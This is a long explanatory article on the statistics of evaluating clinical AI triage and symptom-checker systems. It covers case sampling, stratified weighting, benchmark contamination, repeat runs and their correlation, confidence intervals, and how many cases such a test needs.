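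Other researchers use standardized patients to estimate how often clinics make errors, which is closer to what a hospital wants to know about an AI system. In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, standardized patients with diabetes had 97 consultations at clinics in rural China. On average, the providers covered five of the 29 recommended questions and examinations. Of the providers who gave a diagnosis, 80% recognized diabetes, and of the 94 who gave a treatment plan, 34% gave the correct treatment.

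If we treat the 94 consultations as independent, the 95% interval for the rate of correct treatment is roughly 25% to 44%. This estimate doesn't need a reliability coefficient, because the researchers weren't trying to rank the providers. But the interval only covers how this group of providers treats this diabetes case. The researchers could keep the case the same because they had many providers, whereas a hospital testing one AI system has a single "provider" and has to vary the cases.

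### The dispute over the cause

One explanation, suggested by Elstein's term "content specificity", is that people do well on the problems they know about. *Taking Standardized Patient-Based Examinations to the Next Level* (Petrusa, 2004) describes a study that supports this. Students at one of four teaching hospitals were taught about four neurology problems. In the exam at the end of the placement, they did better than the other students on the cases of dementia and gait disturbance, but no better or worse on the remaining cases.

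Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, however, if performance also varies between two patients with the same diagnosis. In *Understanding context specificity*, Konopasky, Artino and colleagues (2020) investigate another explanation, that a doctor may reach different diagnoses for two patients with the same symptoms and findings because something else about the situation has changed, such as the second patient being angry about the wait.

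Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, questioned whether the case is the right unit. They analysed three exams of the Medical Council of Canada, taken by 6,342 graduating students. Each exam had about 35 short written cases with one or more questions about the key decisions. The interaction between student and question had a variance of 0.1106, more than five times the 0.0195 for the interaction between student and case. A student who chose the right test for a patient might still choose the wrong treatment. For a fixed testing time, reliability was highest with two or three questions per case.

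The larger component of the error variance shrinks with the total number of questions, but the smaller one shrinks only with the number of cases, so a fixed number of questions gives a more precise score when spread over more cases. In an exam with 60 questions, the relative error variance is 0.0022 with one question on each of 60 cases, 0.0028 with three questions on each of 20 cases, and 0.0051 with ten questions on each of six cases. Two or three questions per case did best in the real exams because students also need time to read each new case. Once a case has about six questions, the case contributes more to the error than its questions do. If the ratio of the two components is similar in simulated consultations, a consultation with 20 scored items is well past this point.

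In *Case Specificity*, Kreiter and Bergus (2007) ask whether differences in a clinician's performance from case to case are partly a measurement artifact. Measuring a thumb repeatedly with a ruler gives nearly the same length each time, but an OSCE measures clinical skill with a different station each time and with scoring sheets that capture the skill imperfectly. Some of the variation between stations may therefore be measurement error that psychologists have interpreted as evidence about how doctors think.

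A low correlation between cases is compatible with their argument. Suppose students' true abilities on two cases have a correlation of 0.5, but a single station measures each ability with a reliability of 0.4. The correlation between the two scores will then be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, within the range that Norman gives. Perfect measurement of two abilities with a true correlation of 0.2 would give the same result.

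Most exams can't distinguish between these explanations, because students see each case only once. Shavelson and colleagues had the same problem with practical science tests. In 1993 they blamed low reliability on the choice of tasks, but Cronbach and three other measurement specialists then pointed out that the students had done each task on only one occasion. A student's poor result could mean that the task didn't suit her, or that she would have done it better the next day. Case and occasion are confounded in such data, which means the analysis can't separate their effects. When Shavelson and colleagues reanalysed their data in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* (1999), they found that much of the variation came from students doing better on some tasks than others, and much of it from the same student's results on the same task changing between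 occasions.

This affects which remedies work. Sorting the tasks into similar groups and sampling from each group is inexpensive, but it doesn't reduce variation between occasions. Repeating each task does reduce that variation, by an amount that depends on its cause. The invented exam of ten cases had a residual of 75. The table splits this residual in two ways and compares two uses of ten extra encounters, assuming that students start each repeat afresh.

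| Source of the residual of 75 | 10 cases, once each | 10 cases, twice each | 20 cases, once each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the case: 60 from case, 15 from occasion | 7.5 | 6.75 | 3.75 |
| Mostly the occasion: 15 from case, 60 from occasion | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3.75 |

The three right-hand columns give relative error variances. In both rows, new cases reduce the error more than repeats do, because each new case also brings a new occasion. A tester can therefore decide to sample more cases before the dispute over the cause is settled. The cause matters more to someone who wants to improve performance. Teaching might fix a gap in knowledge about dementia, but it wouldn't fix a scoring sheet that measures the wrong thing.

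### Exam scores and failure rates

The advice to use many different cases also applies to AI systems, but the number of cases that was enough for an exam does not. *Assessment of clinical skills of residents utilizing standardized patients* (1991) reports that one day with 19 standardized patients gave reproducible scores for how 310 residents gathered information and interviewed patients. A program director could use those scores to identify the weaker interviewers, but not to estimate how often a resident would send home a patient with a heart attack.

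The scores are also hard to interpret as failure rates. Petrusa notes that average scores in these exams are nearly always between 65% and 75%, whatever the cases, the school or the curriculum. An average of 70% doesn't mean that students mishandle 30% of their patients. Petrusa suspects that the doctors who write the scoring sheets often expect more than competent care requires. He also points out that a vital step can count for no more than a trivial one. A student who does 70% of the listed items with every patient and never misses anything dangerous would get the same 70% as a student who does everything for seven patients out of ten and nothing useful for the other three.

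A test long enough to rank examinees can also be far too short to estimate an error rate. By the Maastricht figures, 21 ten-minute stations would rank students with a coefficient of 0.80. If an AI system made no dangerous errors in 21 cases drawn at random from its target population, the upper bound on its rate of such errors would still be 13%.

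## Defining the claim and choosing the cases

The hospital's chest-pain test included eight emergencies among its 20 cases because the testers wanted to see how the system handled them. The system missed two, which is 25% of the emergencies and 10% of all encounters. If only one caller in 20 really has an emergency, a system with the same 25% miss rate would miss an emergency in 1.25% of calls. Before writing any cases, the hospital has to decide whether it wants to know the share of emergencies the system misses or the share of all calls in which it misses one.

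### Writing the claim

"The system is 90% accurate at chest-pain triage" is too vague to test. The hospital could test a more specific claim: "When adults phone our advice line about chest pain and talk in English to version 3.2 of the system, with no nurse on the call, in fewer than 5% of emergencies it advises less urgent care than our cardiologists would." This claim specifies the system version, the users, the setting, the kind of error, the target population and the highest error rate the hospital will tolerate.

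The error rate can change with the system, the person entering the symptoms, or the target population. If the vendor replaces the language model behind the product, the hospital has tested a system it no longer uses. A nurse typing in symptoms will describe them differently from a frightened caller. The target population is also easy to get wrong. Symptom checkers, for example, are apps that advise people whether and where to seek care. In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) point out that emergency department patients are a poor sample of the people who use these apps, because many users decide not to go there.

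The tolerable rate needs a denominator. If emergencies make up 5% of calls, a system that misses 39% of them would still meet a limit of "missed emergencies in fewer than 2% of calls". A limit of 5% of emergencies missed is much stricter, and the hospital could base it on how often its nurses under-triage emergencies now.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, published guidance in 2022 on software that marks possible abnormalities in radiology images. The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the target population, the intended user and the software version, and that they fix the correct answers, the scoring rules and the main outcomes before the test. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't cover systems that talk to patients, but the same reasoning applies to them. Someone who defines "under-triage" after reading the transcripts can choose a definition that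 lets the system pass. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers adjust their statistical analysis when they make several claims. If a hospital tests ten independent claims, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is about 40%.

### These cases, or all cases like them

The claim also has to make clear whether it covers only the tested cases. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential questions similar to those. In generalizability theory, the questions are a fixed facet for benchmark accuracy and a random facet for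 generalized accuracy. Evaluators often report a single percentage without making clear which they mean, according to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work.

Take a system that always handles 90 of a test's 100 cases correctly and always fails the other ten. If the testers ran the test again, they would get the same ten errors, so the error rate on these cases is exactly 10%, with no uncertainty. But another 100 cases might include six that the system can't handle, or 14. As an estimate for the wider population, the 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. With n cases and k runs of each:

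error variance for the tested cases = within-case variance/(nk)

error variance for the wider population = between-case variance/n + within-case variance/(nk)

The between-case term widens the intervals for the broader population, and repeat runs don't reduce it. Two systems can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, for example when two AI scribes are compared on the same two recordings.

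Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models. For right-or-wrong answers, these statistical models usually work with odds instead of percentages. The AI system's ability and the question's difficulty together set the odds of a correct answer. A system that gets 95% of questions right has odds of 19 to 1, and a question easy enough to triple those odds raises the chance of a correct answer to 98%. Unlike analysis of variance, these models never predict a chance above 100%.

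The mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages, but with narrower intervals because they make more assumptions about the data, some of which testers can check. They also estimate how difficult each question is and how much of the variation lies between questions rather than within them. The language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from a reasoning benchmark, one about small tables of data on penguins and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Answers to the same question were more consistent on the penguin task, but performance varied more between questions. Repeat runs would therefore add less information about the penguin task than about the logic task, although the average scores don't show this.

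A hospital that tests one system can make this separation only by running cases more than once. It can't safely rely on doctors to say which cases are hard. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, NIST found that the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 language models.

### Drawing cases from real use

An accuracy estimate applies only to cases like those in the test. If doctors write the test cases from textbooks, the estimate applies to textbook cases. This has been a problem for symptom checkers, since many evaluations have reused or imitated 45 cases that Semigran and colleagues published in 2015, drawn partly from textbooks for medical students. Fifteen of the cases are emergencies, 15 need a doctor but not urgently, and 15 need only self-care.

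Kopka and colleagues built an alternative set of 45 cases from posts on a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms and doctors reply. Based on what people type into symptom checkers, they set a quota for each complaint, such as five cases of muscle or bone pain and one of chest pain. They then drew posts at random from a two-week period until the quotas were full. They reviewed 526 posts and rejected 423 as unsuitable, for instance because the writer had already seen a doctor or gave too few details. They left the patients' wording alone apart from small corrections.

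Symptom checkers gave the right advice on 48.9% of the older cases and 67.8% of the new ones. The app that ranked first on the older cases tied for seventh on the new ones, and the app that had ranked eighth tied for first. Some of the gap may come from differences in method. The older results came from an earlier study, and for the new cases Kopka and colleagues counted an answer as correct if either of the two people entering the symptoms got the right advice. Their comparison of five language models is better controlled, because one person gave both sets of cases to each model with the same prompt. The models averaged 57.8% on the older cases and 67.6% on the new ones, and one moved from fifth place to second.

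A hospital with an advice line has a better source than a forum, because it has records of its own calls. It can start by listing what might affect the system's errors:

- the complaint, such as pressure, stabbing pain or palpitations
- the urgency
- the patient group, such as older people or people with diabetes
- the communication conditions, such as a bad line, an interpreter, or a daughter calling for her father

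Five complaints, three levels of urgency, four patient groups and three communication conditions make 180 combinations, more than most hospitals could write cases for. It's more practical to divide the calls into groups, called strata, by the one or two features that matter most to the claim. For the chest-pain system this would be urgency. The hospital then draws calls at random within each stratum and writes a case from each call. Afterwards it can check whether the other features are present and draw more calls if, for example, the claim includes calls with an interpreter but none were drawn.

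Drawing whole calls also keeps symptoms, ages and diagnoses together as they occur in real patients. Kopka and colleagues give the example of chest pain with shortness of breath, which most likely means a heart attack in an 85-year-old and a panic attack in a 20-year-old. Testers who combine ages and diagnoses freely break this link. Changing one detail at a time can help show why a system fails, but not how often it will fail in use.

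### Testing more emergencies and weighting the result

A small representative sample contains very few emergencies. The 45 cases from Reddit included two. If a system handled both correctly, the upper bound on its error rate in emergencies would be 78%.

Testers can get round this by including more emergencies than occur in practice and correcting for it afterwards. Imagine a system for a general advice line, where 95% of calls are routine and 5% are emergencies. It errs in 2% of routine calls and 20% of emergencies. If half the test cases are emergencies, the testers should expect errors in 11% of encounters. To estimate the error rate in actual use, they multiply the rate in each stratum by that stratum's share of calls:

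0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%

The variance of the weighted rate is the sum of the variances of the strata's estimated rates, each multiplied by the square of that stratum's share. With 100 cases in each stratum, this is 0.95² × (0.02 × 0.98)/100 + 0.05² × (0.2 × 0.8)/100 = 0.00018, which gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The table compares three ways of dividing 200 cases.

| Routine cases | Emergencies | Expected rate without weighting | Expected rate with weighting | Standard error for emergencies | Standard error for the weighted rate |
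|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 10 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 12.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 150 | 50 | 6.5% | 2.9% | 5.7 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 100 | 11% | 2.9% | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |

Splitting the cases equally between emergencies and routine encounters cuts the standard error for emergencies by two thirds and barely changes the standard error for the overall rate. Using 50 emergencies instead of ten reduces both. Outcomes vary more among emergencies, so each extra emergency adds more information than the routine case it replaces.

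The weights have to come from records of real use, and an error in them affects the result. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (Seidel, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million contacts with Germany's medical on-call service. The triage software rated 7.1% of them as emergencies and recommended an ambulance for 5.0%. With 7.1% as the weight instead of 5%, the overall error rate in the example would be 3.3%. The hospital can also reweight the same results for another setting. In a clinic where 30% of patients had emergencies, the rate would be 7.4% if the system did as well within each stratum there. Weighting can't make up for a stratum with no cases in it.

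Seidel and colleagues used weights on a much larger scale. They took a random sample of 50,000 contacts, used software to group similar ones, and produced one written case for each of 514 groups. Each case has a weight equal to the size of its group, so an error on a case that represents 400 contacts counts ten times as much as one on a case that represents 40. They generally left out groups with fewer than 30 contacts, but kept 16 small groups made up entirely of emergencies.

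Seidel and colleagues' weighted cases still don't match the sample exactly. Women make up 71% of the weighted cases but 57% of the sample, because a typical case from a mostly female group is usually a woman. Children aged 9 to 13 make up 0.2% of the weighted cases, compared with 2.2% of the sample. Typical cases also leave out the unusual patients in each group, so a system that fails mainly on those patients would probably look better than it is. The researchers plan to have doctors review the cases before releasing them, because an early review found some contradictory timelines.

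The FDA accepts test sets with extra diseased or difficult cases but warns that the results may not generalize to the intended population. It suggests reporting them alongside results for consecutive patients from each site. It objects to choosing the extra cases by how the software performs on them. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used cases based on reports of past triage errors. Such cases can show whether software would repeat those errors, but testers can't turn the result into an everyday error rate unless they know how common such cases are.

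### Dropping cases that don't fit

Exam designers routinely remove questions that don't help to rank students. They check each question's difficulty, the share of students who get it right, and its item-total correlation, which measures whether students who get it right also tend to do well on the other questions. A negative correlation means that stronger students tend to do worse on that question, perhaps because the answer key is wrong.

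Kopka and Feufel applied these measures to the 45 Reddit cases in *Statistical refinement of case vignettes for digital health research*. They and two colleagues had used the same measures in 2023 to re-analyse two published audits of symptom checkers. Some of the apps had given no advice on the harder cases, so their published accuracy overstated what they could do. Once the researchers allowed for the difficulty of the cases each app had answered, most apps changed rank. Many of the cases had item-total correlations near or below zero.

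Kopka and Feufel removed the Reddit cases that nobody solved and those with negative correlations. Then they kept the cases with the highest correlations for each complaint, which left 27 of the 45. Accuracy on the 27 cases correlated with accuracy on all 45 at 0.995 for symptom checkers and 0.846 for laypeople. As with the shortened West Indies exam, some of this agreement is automatic, because the 27 cases are part of the 45.

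More importantly for an error rate, a correlation doesn't show whether scores have risen or fallen overall. It would be perfect even if every app scored ten points higher on the shorter set. For the language models, such a change could be large, because all five failed the same nine cases. Their average accuracy on all 45 cases was 67.6%. Without those nine, the same answers would have scored 84.5%, and the error rate would have fallen from 32.4% to 15.5%. Kopka and Feufel did not remove these cases. They could calculate an item-total correlation for only 13 of the 45 cases, and seven of those correlations were negative. They concluded that tests of language models should keep the full set.

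*How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) combines this work into a framework called SCARF. Testers first define the use case and the target population, and sample real patient cases in proportion to how common they are. Two panels of doctors agree on the correct advice. The testers then try the cases on a few symptom checkers and remove any case with a zero or negative item-total correlation. They may keep a case that no symptom checker solves if doctors can solve it and it is clinically plausible, because removing it would inflate the symptom checkers' scores.

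At least two people should enter every case. In *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes* (2022), six people entered 139 cases into the same symptom checker, and agreement on the triage advice was only moderate (kappa 0.48). SCARF also calls for separate accuracy figures at each level of urgency. Apps that do well go on to a study with users and then to a clinical trial.

SCARF recommends using at least 45 cases and setting the number with a power analysis, which calculates how many cases are needed to detect a given difference. Kopka and Feufel describe the minimum as pragmatic, because there is no evidence on the best number and one person can write and enter 45 cases in a reasonable time. *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy* notes that earlier evaluations used from three to 400 cases. If a system made no errors in 45 randomly drawn cases, the upper bound on its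 error rate would be 6.4%. If 15 of the 45 were emergencies, the upper bound for emergencies alone would be 18%.

SCARF's exception for unsolved cases makes sense for an error rate, but its rule on item-total correlations doesn't. Real callers include people with awkward problems, and a case that strong systems fail and weak ones pass may point to a danger in the strong ones. The correlations are also very imprecise with only 13 symptom checkers, so a case whose true correlation is zero could easily show −0.3 or +0.3 by chance. Testers who want an error rate should respond to a negative correlation by having doctors who haven't seen the systems' results recheck the script and the answer marked correct. If neither is wrong, the case should stay.

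### Keeping the cases secret and replacing them

Even a well-chosen set of cases underestimates the error rate if the system's developers have used it. The cases may have entered the training data, which researchers call contamination. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit that found significant contamination in more than 16% of a widely used benchmark for the language model Llama 2.

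Medical benchmarks that keep adding new cases give an idea of how much contamination can raise scores. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 language models scored lower on cases published after their training data ended than on the full set, though the largest drop was only about four points. In *LiveClin* (2026), GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on older cases and nearly ten points less on newer ones. Contamination is only one possible cause of these drops. Medical knowledge also changes, as both papers acknowledge, and the newer cases may have been harder.

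Developers can also fit a system to a test without training on it. If a vendor tries ten versions on the same 100 cases, each with a true error rate of 10%, and reports the best, that version will show an error rate of just under 6% on average. This assumes the versions' errors are unrelated, and the gap between the reported and true rates is smaller if they tend to fail on the same cases. The vendor needs only the total scores to do this, so hiding the text of the cases doesn't prevent it.

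The FDA therefore discourages repeated use of test data. If manufacturers do reuse data, the agency recommends drawing each test at random from a pool that grows over time, limiting how often a case can be used, and retiring cases that no longer reflect current practice. Only the assessment team should have access to the cases, and a log should record every use. NIST (2026) has started a programme that tests AI models on hidden data in a closed environment, partly to limit contamination.

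When the system runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may receive every case during the first run. The contract can forbid the vendor from keeping the transcripts or training on them, but the hospital should still write new cases for the next version. If it also keeps some of the old ones, it can follow the FDA's advice to report results separately for new and reused cases. A system that does much better on the reused cases may have been tuned to them.

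## Calculating the number of cases and repeat runs

To work out how many cases to write, the hospital has to decide how large an absolute standard error it can accept. A medical school would choose enough cases to reach a generalizability coefficient of about 0.80, but the hospital can't calculate that coefficient for a single AI system.

### A separate error probability for each case

Suppose every case has its own error probability, the share of runs in which the system would err if the testers ran that case over and over. The smoker with pressure in his chest might have an error probability of 55%, and the woman who strained a muscle at the gym might have 0%. The error rate, p, is the average of these probabilities over all cases in the target population.

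A single run of a randomly drawn case has a variance of p(1 − p). Part of this is between-case variance, because some cases have higher error probabilities than others. The rest is within-case variance, because the system doesn't always handle the same case in the same way. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them data variance and prediction variance. The within-case correlation, ρ, is the between-case share of the total:

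ρ = between-case variance/[p(1 − p)]

The earlier formula for the wider population then gives the variance of the error rate measured over n cases with r runs of each:

p(1 − p)ρ/n + p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/(nr) = p(1 − p)[1 + (r − 1)ρ]/(nr)

At an error rate of 10%, ρ is 0 if every case goes wrong in 10% of its runs, and 1 if the same 10% of cases go wrong in every run and the others never do. It is 0.5 if two cases in every 11 go wrong in 55% of their runs and the other nine never do. A system that has just failed a case then has a 55% chance of failing it again on the next run, compared with a 10% chance of failing a new case.

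The model assumes that runs of the same case are independent once the case's error probability is fixed. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model for tests of computer code and warns that this assumption fails if the provider stores and reuses answers or changes the system during the test. The assumption also fails if the system remembers earlier conversations.

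### What repeat runs are worth

If the error rate is 10% and ρ is 0.5, and the hospital runs 20 cases five times each, the variance is 0.09 × 3/100 = 0.0027 and the standard error is 5.2 percentage points. Running 100 different cases once each would reduce the standard error to 3.0 points.

The 3 in this calculation is the design effect, 1 + (r − 1)ρ. It is the factor by which repeating cases increases the variance, compared with using a different case for every encounter. Dividing the 100 encounters by 3 gives an effective sample size of about 33, so the test is about as precise as one with 33 different cases.

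| Design | Encounters | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cases, once each | 20 | 20 | 6.7 points |
| 20 cases, 5 times each | 100 | 33 | 5.2 points |
| 20 cases, 50 times each | 1,000 | 39 | 4.8 points |
| 40 cases, once each | 40 | 40 | 4.7 points |
| 100 cases, once each | 100 | 100 | 3.0 points |

However often the hospital runs its 20 cases, the variance can't fall below p(1 − p)ρ/n, which here gives a standard error of 4.7 points. The hospital could get the same standard error from 40 encounters by writing 20 more cases and running all 40 once.

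Testers sometimes run a whole benchmark several times and use the variation in the total score as its margin of error. This variation reflects only the within-case variance, so with 20 cases run five times, it would give a standard error of about 2.1 points instead of 5.2. The smaller figure is correct for the system's error rate on those 20 cases, but not for its error rate on the hospital's patients. The total score can also be stable while individual answers vary. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), the language model GPT-5.6 Sol answered two sets of clinical questions five times. The standard deviation of the overall score was at most 0.4 points, although between 15% and 30% of the questions got different scores in different runs, depending on the question set and method.

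Treating every run as an independent encounter is also a mistake. Zhou and colleagues gave 99 programming problems to 16 language models, five times each. When they treated the 495 runs per model as independent, the 95% confidence intervals were typically half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the same 99 problems. In simulations, these intervals contained the true rate for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate.

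### Cases needed for a given margin

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For a margin of d and one run of each case, the hospital needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

Running each case r times multiplies the number of cases needed by [1 + (r − 1)ρ]/r, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. For five runs and a ρ of 0.5, the factor is 0.6.

| Expected error rate and margin | Cases, run once each | Cases, run 5 times each (ρ = 0.5) | Encounters with 5 runs |
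|---|---|---|---|
| 10% ± 5 points | 138 | 83 | 415 |
| 10% ± 2 points | 864 | 519 | 2,595 |
| 5% ± 2 points | 456 | 274 | 1,370 |
| 1% ± 0.5 points | 1,521 | 913 | 4,565 |

These are counts of only the kind of case the claim is about. If the hospital wants to know what share of emergencies the system misses, all 138 cases in the first row have to be emergencies.

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) expected about 80% of the models' answers to be clinically acceptable, and chose 150 questions about breathing problems to get a margin of error of 6.4 percentage points. They note that this sample size wasn't meant to give precise results for rare safety errors or for subgroups. Only 50 of the questions described emergencies, and ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough for four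 of them, or 8% (95% interval about 3% to 19%). A hospital that cares most about missed emergencies should choose the number of emergency cases first.

Showing that an error rate is below a limit can take more cases than the table lists. Suppose the system misses 3% of emergencies and the hospital wants to show that it misses fewer than 5%. A margin of error of 2 percentage points requires about 280 emergencies, but the measured rate will be above 3% in about half of such tests, and the interval will then usually extend past 5%. The hospital needs about 630 emergencies to have an 80% chance of getting a one-sided upper bound below 5%.

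### Intervals for small tests

The table uses the normal approximation, which also put the lower end of the chest-pain interval below zero. With 100 cases and a true error rate of 1%, 37% of tests find no errors, and the approximation then gives an interval from 0% to 0%. Across all tests with these numbers, the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. With 20 cases and a true rate of 10%, it contains the true rate 88% of the time. A common rule of thumb is to use the approximation only when the test is likely to produce at least ten errors.

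The exact interval is safer for smaller tests but is often wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is usually narrower. It includes every possible true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from the possible true rate instead of the measured one. For two errors in 20 encounters, the Wilson interval is 2.8% to 30.1%, compared with 1.2% to 31.7% for the exact interval. Wilson intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but less often for some combinations of error rate and sample size.

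Both methods assume independent encounters. If the hospital found ten errors in 100 encounters across 20 cases, a Wilson interval that ignored the repeats would be 5.5% to 17.4%. Using the effective sample size of 33 would widen it to 3.6% to 24.6%.

Another method, the cluster bootstrap, doesn't need an estimate of ρ. The testers draw 20 cases at random from their 20 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keep all the runs of each case together. They calculate the error rate, repeat this at least a thousand times, and take the range of the middle 95% of the results. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues with 99 problems, such intervals contained the true rate 93.5% to 95.6% of the time.

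The bootstrap is less reliable when only a few cases produce any errors. If the system fails on only two of 20 cases, about 12% of the resamples contain neither case and give an error rate of zero. In a test this small, the hospital can calculate an exact interval from the first run of each case and use the repeats only to study consistency. Xiao and colleagues asked every question twice but used only the first answers for their main comparison.

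### Estimating ρ in a pilot

To find out how much repeat runs would help, the hospital can first test a smaller set of cases. It should choose them the same way as for the full test and run each at least twice, in separate conversations.

With two runs per case, the within-case variance is half the share of cases whose runs disagree. With a larger number of runs, r, the testers average q(1 − q) × r/(r − 1) across cases, where q is the share of a case's runs that went wrong.

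For example, the hospital runs 50 cases twice. The system errs both times on three cases, once on four, and never on the other 43. That is ten errors in 100 encounters, so p is 10% and the total variance is 0.09. The two runs disagree for 8% of the cases, so the within-case variance is 0.04, and

ρ = 1 − 0.04/0.09 = 0.56

For a margin of 5 points, the full test would then need 138 cases run once, 108 run twice or 90 run five times. The pilot cases can count towards that number if nobody changes the system, the cases or the grading rules because of the pilot results.

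This estimate of ρ is very uncertain because it depends on seven cases. If one of the three cases that went wrong twice had gone wrong only once, ρ would have been 0.39. If one of the other four had gone wrong twice, it would have been 0.69. An approximate 95% interval is 0.2 to 0.9, so the full test could need from 50 to 127 cases with five runs each. The error rate is uncertain too. If it is really 15%, the number of cases needed with one run each rises from 138 to 196.

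To check how well a pilot predicts ρ, Zhou and colleagues split their problems in half. Estimates from two or three runs of one half differed from the ρ of the other half by about 0.1 on average. Using all five runs reduced the difference only to 0.08, because most of it came from the two halves containing different problems. More pilot cases would therefore have helped more than extra runs. Their models failed between 13% and 69% of the problems, so they had more failures from which to estimate ρ than a clinical pilot of the same size with a 10% error rate would.

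The cautious choice is to plan as if ρ were 1 and write as many cases as would be needed if each were run once. Repeat runs can then only make the result more precise than planned.

### Correlations in published tests

Published tests can show whether a pilot's estimate is plausible. Xiao and colleagues put each question to three models twice, about ten days apart, and compared whether the two answers were clinically acceptable. Kappa, which is close to ρ for yes/no outcomes, was 0.78, 0.68 and 0.59 for the three models. The researchers couldn't rule out that the companies had changed the models between rounds. Any such change would probably have lowered kappa.

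Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*. They had a language model write patient scenarios from 354 articles in BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work organised by condition. They selected 3,200 scenarios, 800 each on possible diagnoses, investigations, treatment and complications. Seven of Google's Gemini models each wrote a management plan for every scenario five times. One of the seven, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded all the plans on a four-point scale and also scored highest. Without web search or access to the articles, it followed their recommendations in 83.1% of its plans (95% interval 82.0% to 84.3%). The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling whole scenarios, keeping all five runs of each together.

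The widths of these intervals imply a ρ of about 0.65 to 0.8, depending on the model. For the best model, ρ was about 0.72, so its 16,000 plans gave about as much information as 4,100 independent ones. A single run of each scenario would have given a margin of 1.3 points instead of 1.1. The same calculation for major deviations, such as a dangerous drug or a missed life-threatening sign, gives a ρ of roughly 0.55 to 0.8. Only 0.5% to 0.8% of the plans contained one, but a model that made such a mistake in one run would usually make it again in the next. Some of the variation between runs may come from the automatic grading rather than the plans.

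Zhou and colleagues found values from 0.59 to 0.95 for computer code. On average, the models got the same result, pass or fail, in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. For a typical model, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval by only 14% compared with a single run.

All these values come from written questions with a single answer. A consultation could have a lower ρ, because an AI-played patient also varies from run to run, and one different question early on can change the rest of the conversation. In *MedPI*, nine language models each talked to most of 366 AI-played patients two or three times, for a total of 7,097 conversations, typically about 834 per model. If ρ were 0.5, 834 conversations would give as much information as about 510 conversations, each with a different patient. If it were 0.7, the equivalent would be about 440. The published results are averages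 over each model's conversations, but the scores for individual conversations are public, so anyone planning a similar test could use them to estimate ρ for consultations. One model, MedGemma, had only 421 conversations because of technical failures. Missing runs like these can also bias the error rate if they happen more often with difficult patients.

*MedDDC-Eval* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) also tested conversations, running each of 170 simulated consultations in Chinese five times. It treated the case as the unit of analysis and resampled cases to calculate intervals. Extra training raised one model's overall score by 9.6 points (interval 7.6 to 11.8) on the 100 cases from hospital records and by 4.6 points (interval 2.4 to 6.8) on the 70 cases from online consultations.

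The value of ρ also depends on the system's settings. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models on 50 tasks, such as ordering a test or a referral, in a simulated medical record system. The models attempted every task five times at two levels of randomness. The pass/fail result changed between runs for between five and 21 of the 50 tasks, depending on the model and setting.

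With randomness turned off and the server handling one request at a time, repeated requests always produced the same text, so repeat runs would have added nothing. Some answers varied again when the server was also handling other requests. A pilot should therefore use the same settings as the deployed system and, if possible, the same servers.

Pass/fail results can also hide variation. With the larger model at the higher level of randomness, the orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks where the model ordered anything. But in 22 of those tasks, the model failed all five runs, so the pass/fail results were identical. If some wrong orders are much more dangerous than others, the hospital needs to score them separately.

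Bellibatlu and colleagues also warn against comparing tests by the share of tasks that varied at least once, because that share can only grow with more runs. The same is true of the share of cases that ever went wrong. With an error rate of 10% and a ρ of 0.5, under a common statistical model, 21% of cases would go wrong at least once in five runs and 26% in ten, although the average error rate would still be 10%.

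### Dividing a budget between cases and runs

Repeat runs can be worthwhile when cases are expensive and runs are cheap. If a case costs C to write and each run costs R, a test costs n(C + rR). The number of runs that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget is

r = √[(C/R) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Suppose each case costs $200 to write and check, and each run costs $20, mostly for a doctor's time to grade it. If ρ is 0.5, the best number of runs per case is √10, or about three. The table shows what the hospital could do with $10,000 at an error rate of 10%.

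| Runs per case | Cases | Encounters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 4.5 points |
| 3 | 38 | 114 | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 33 | 165 | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 25 | 250 | 4.4 points |

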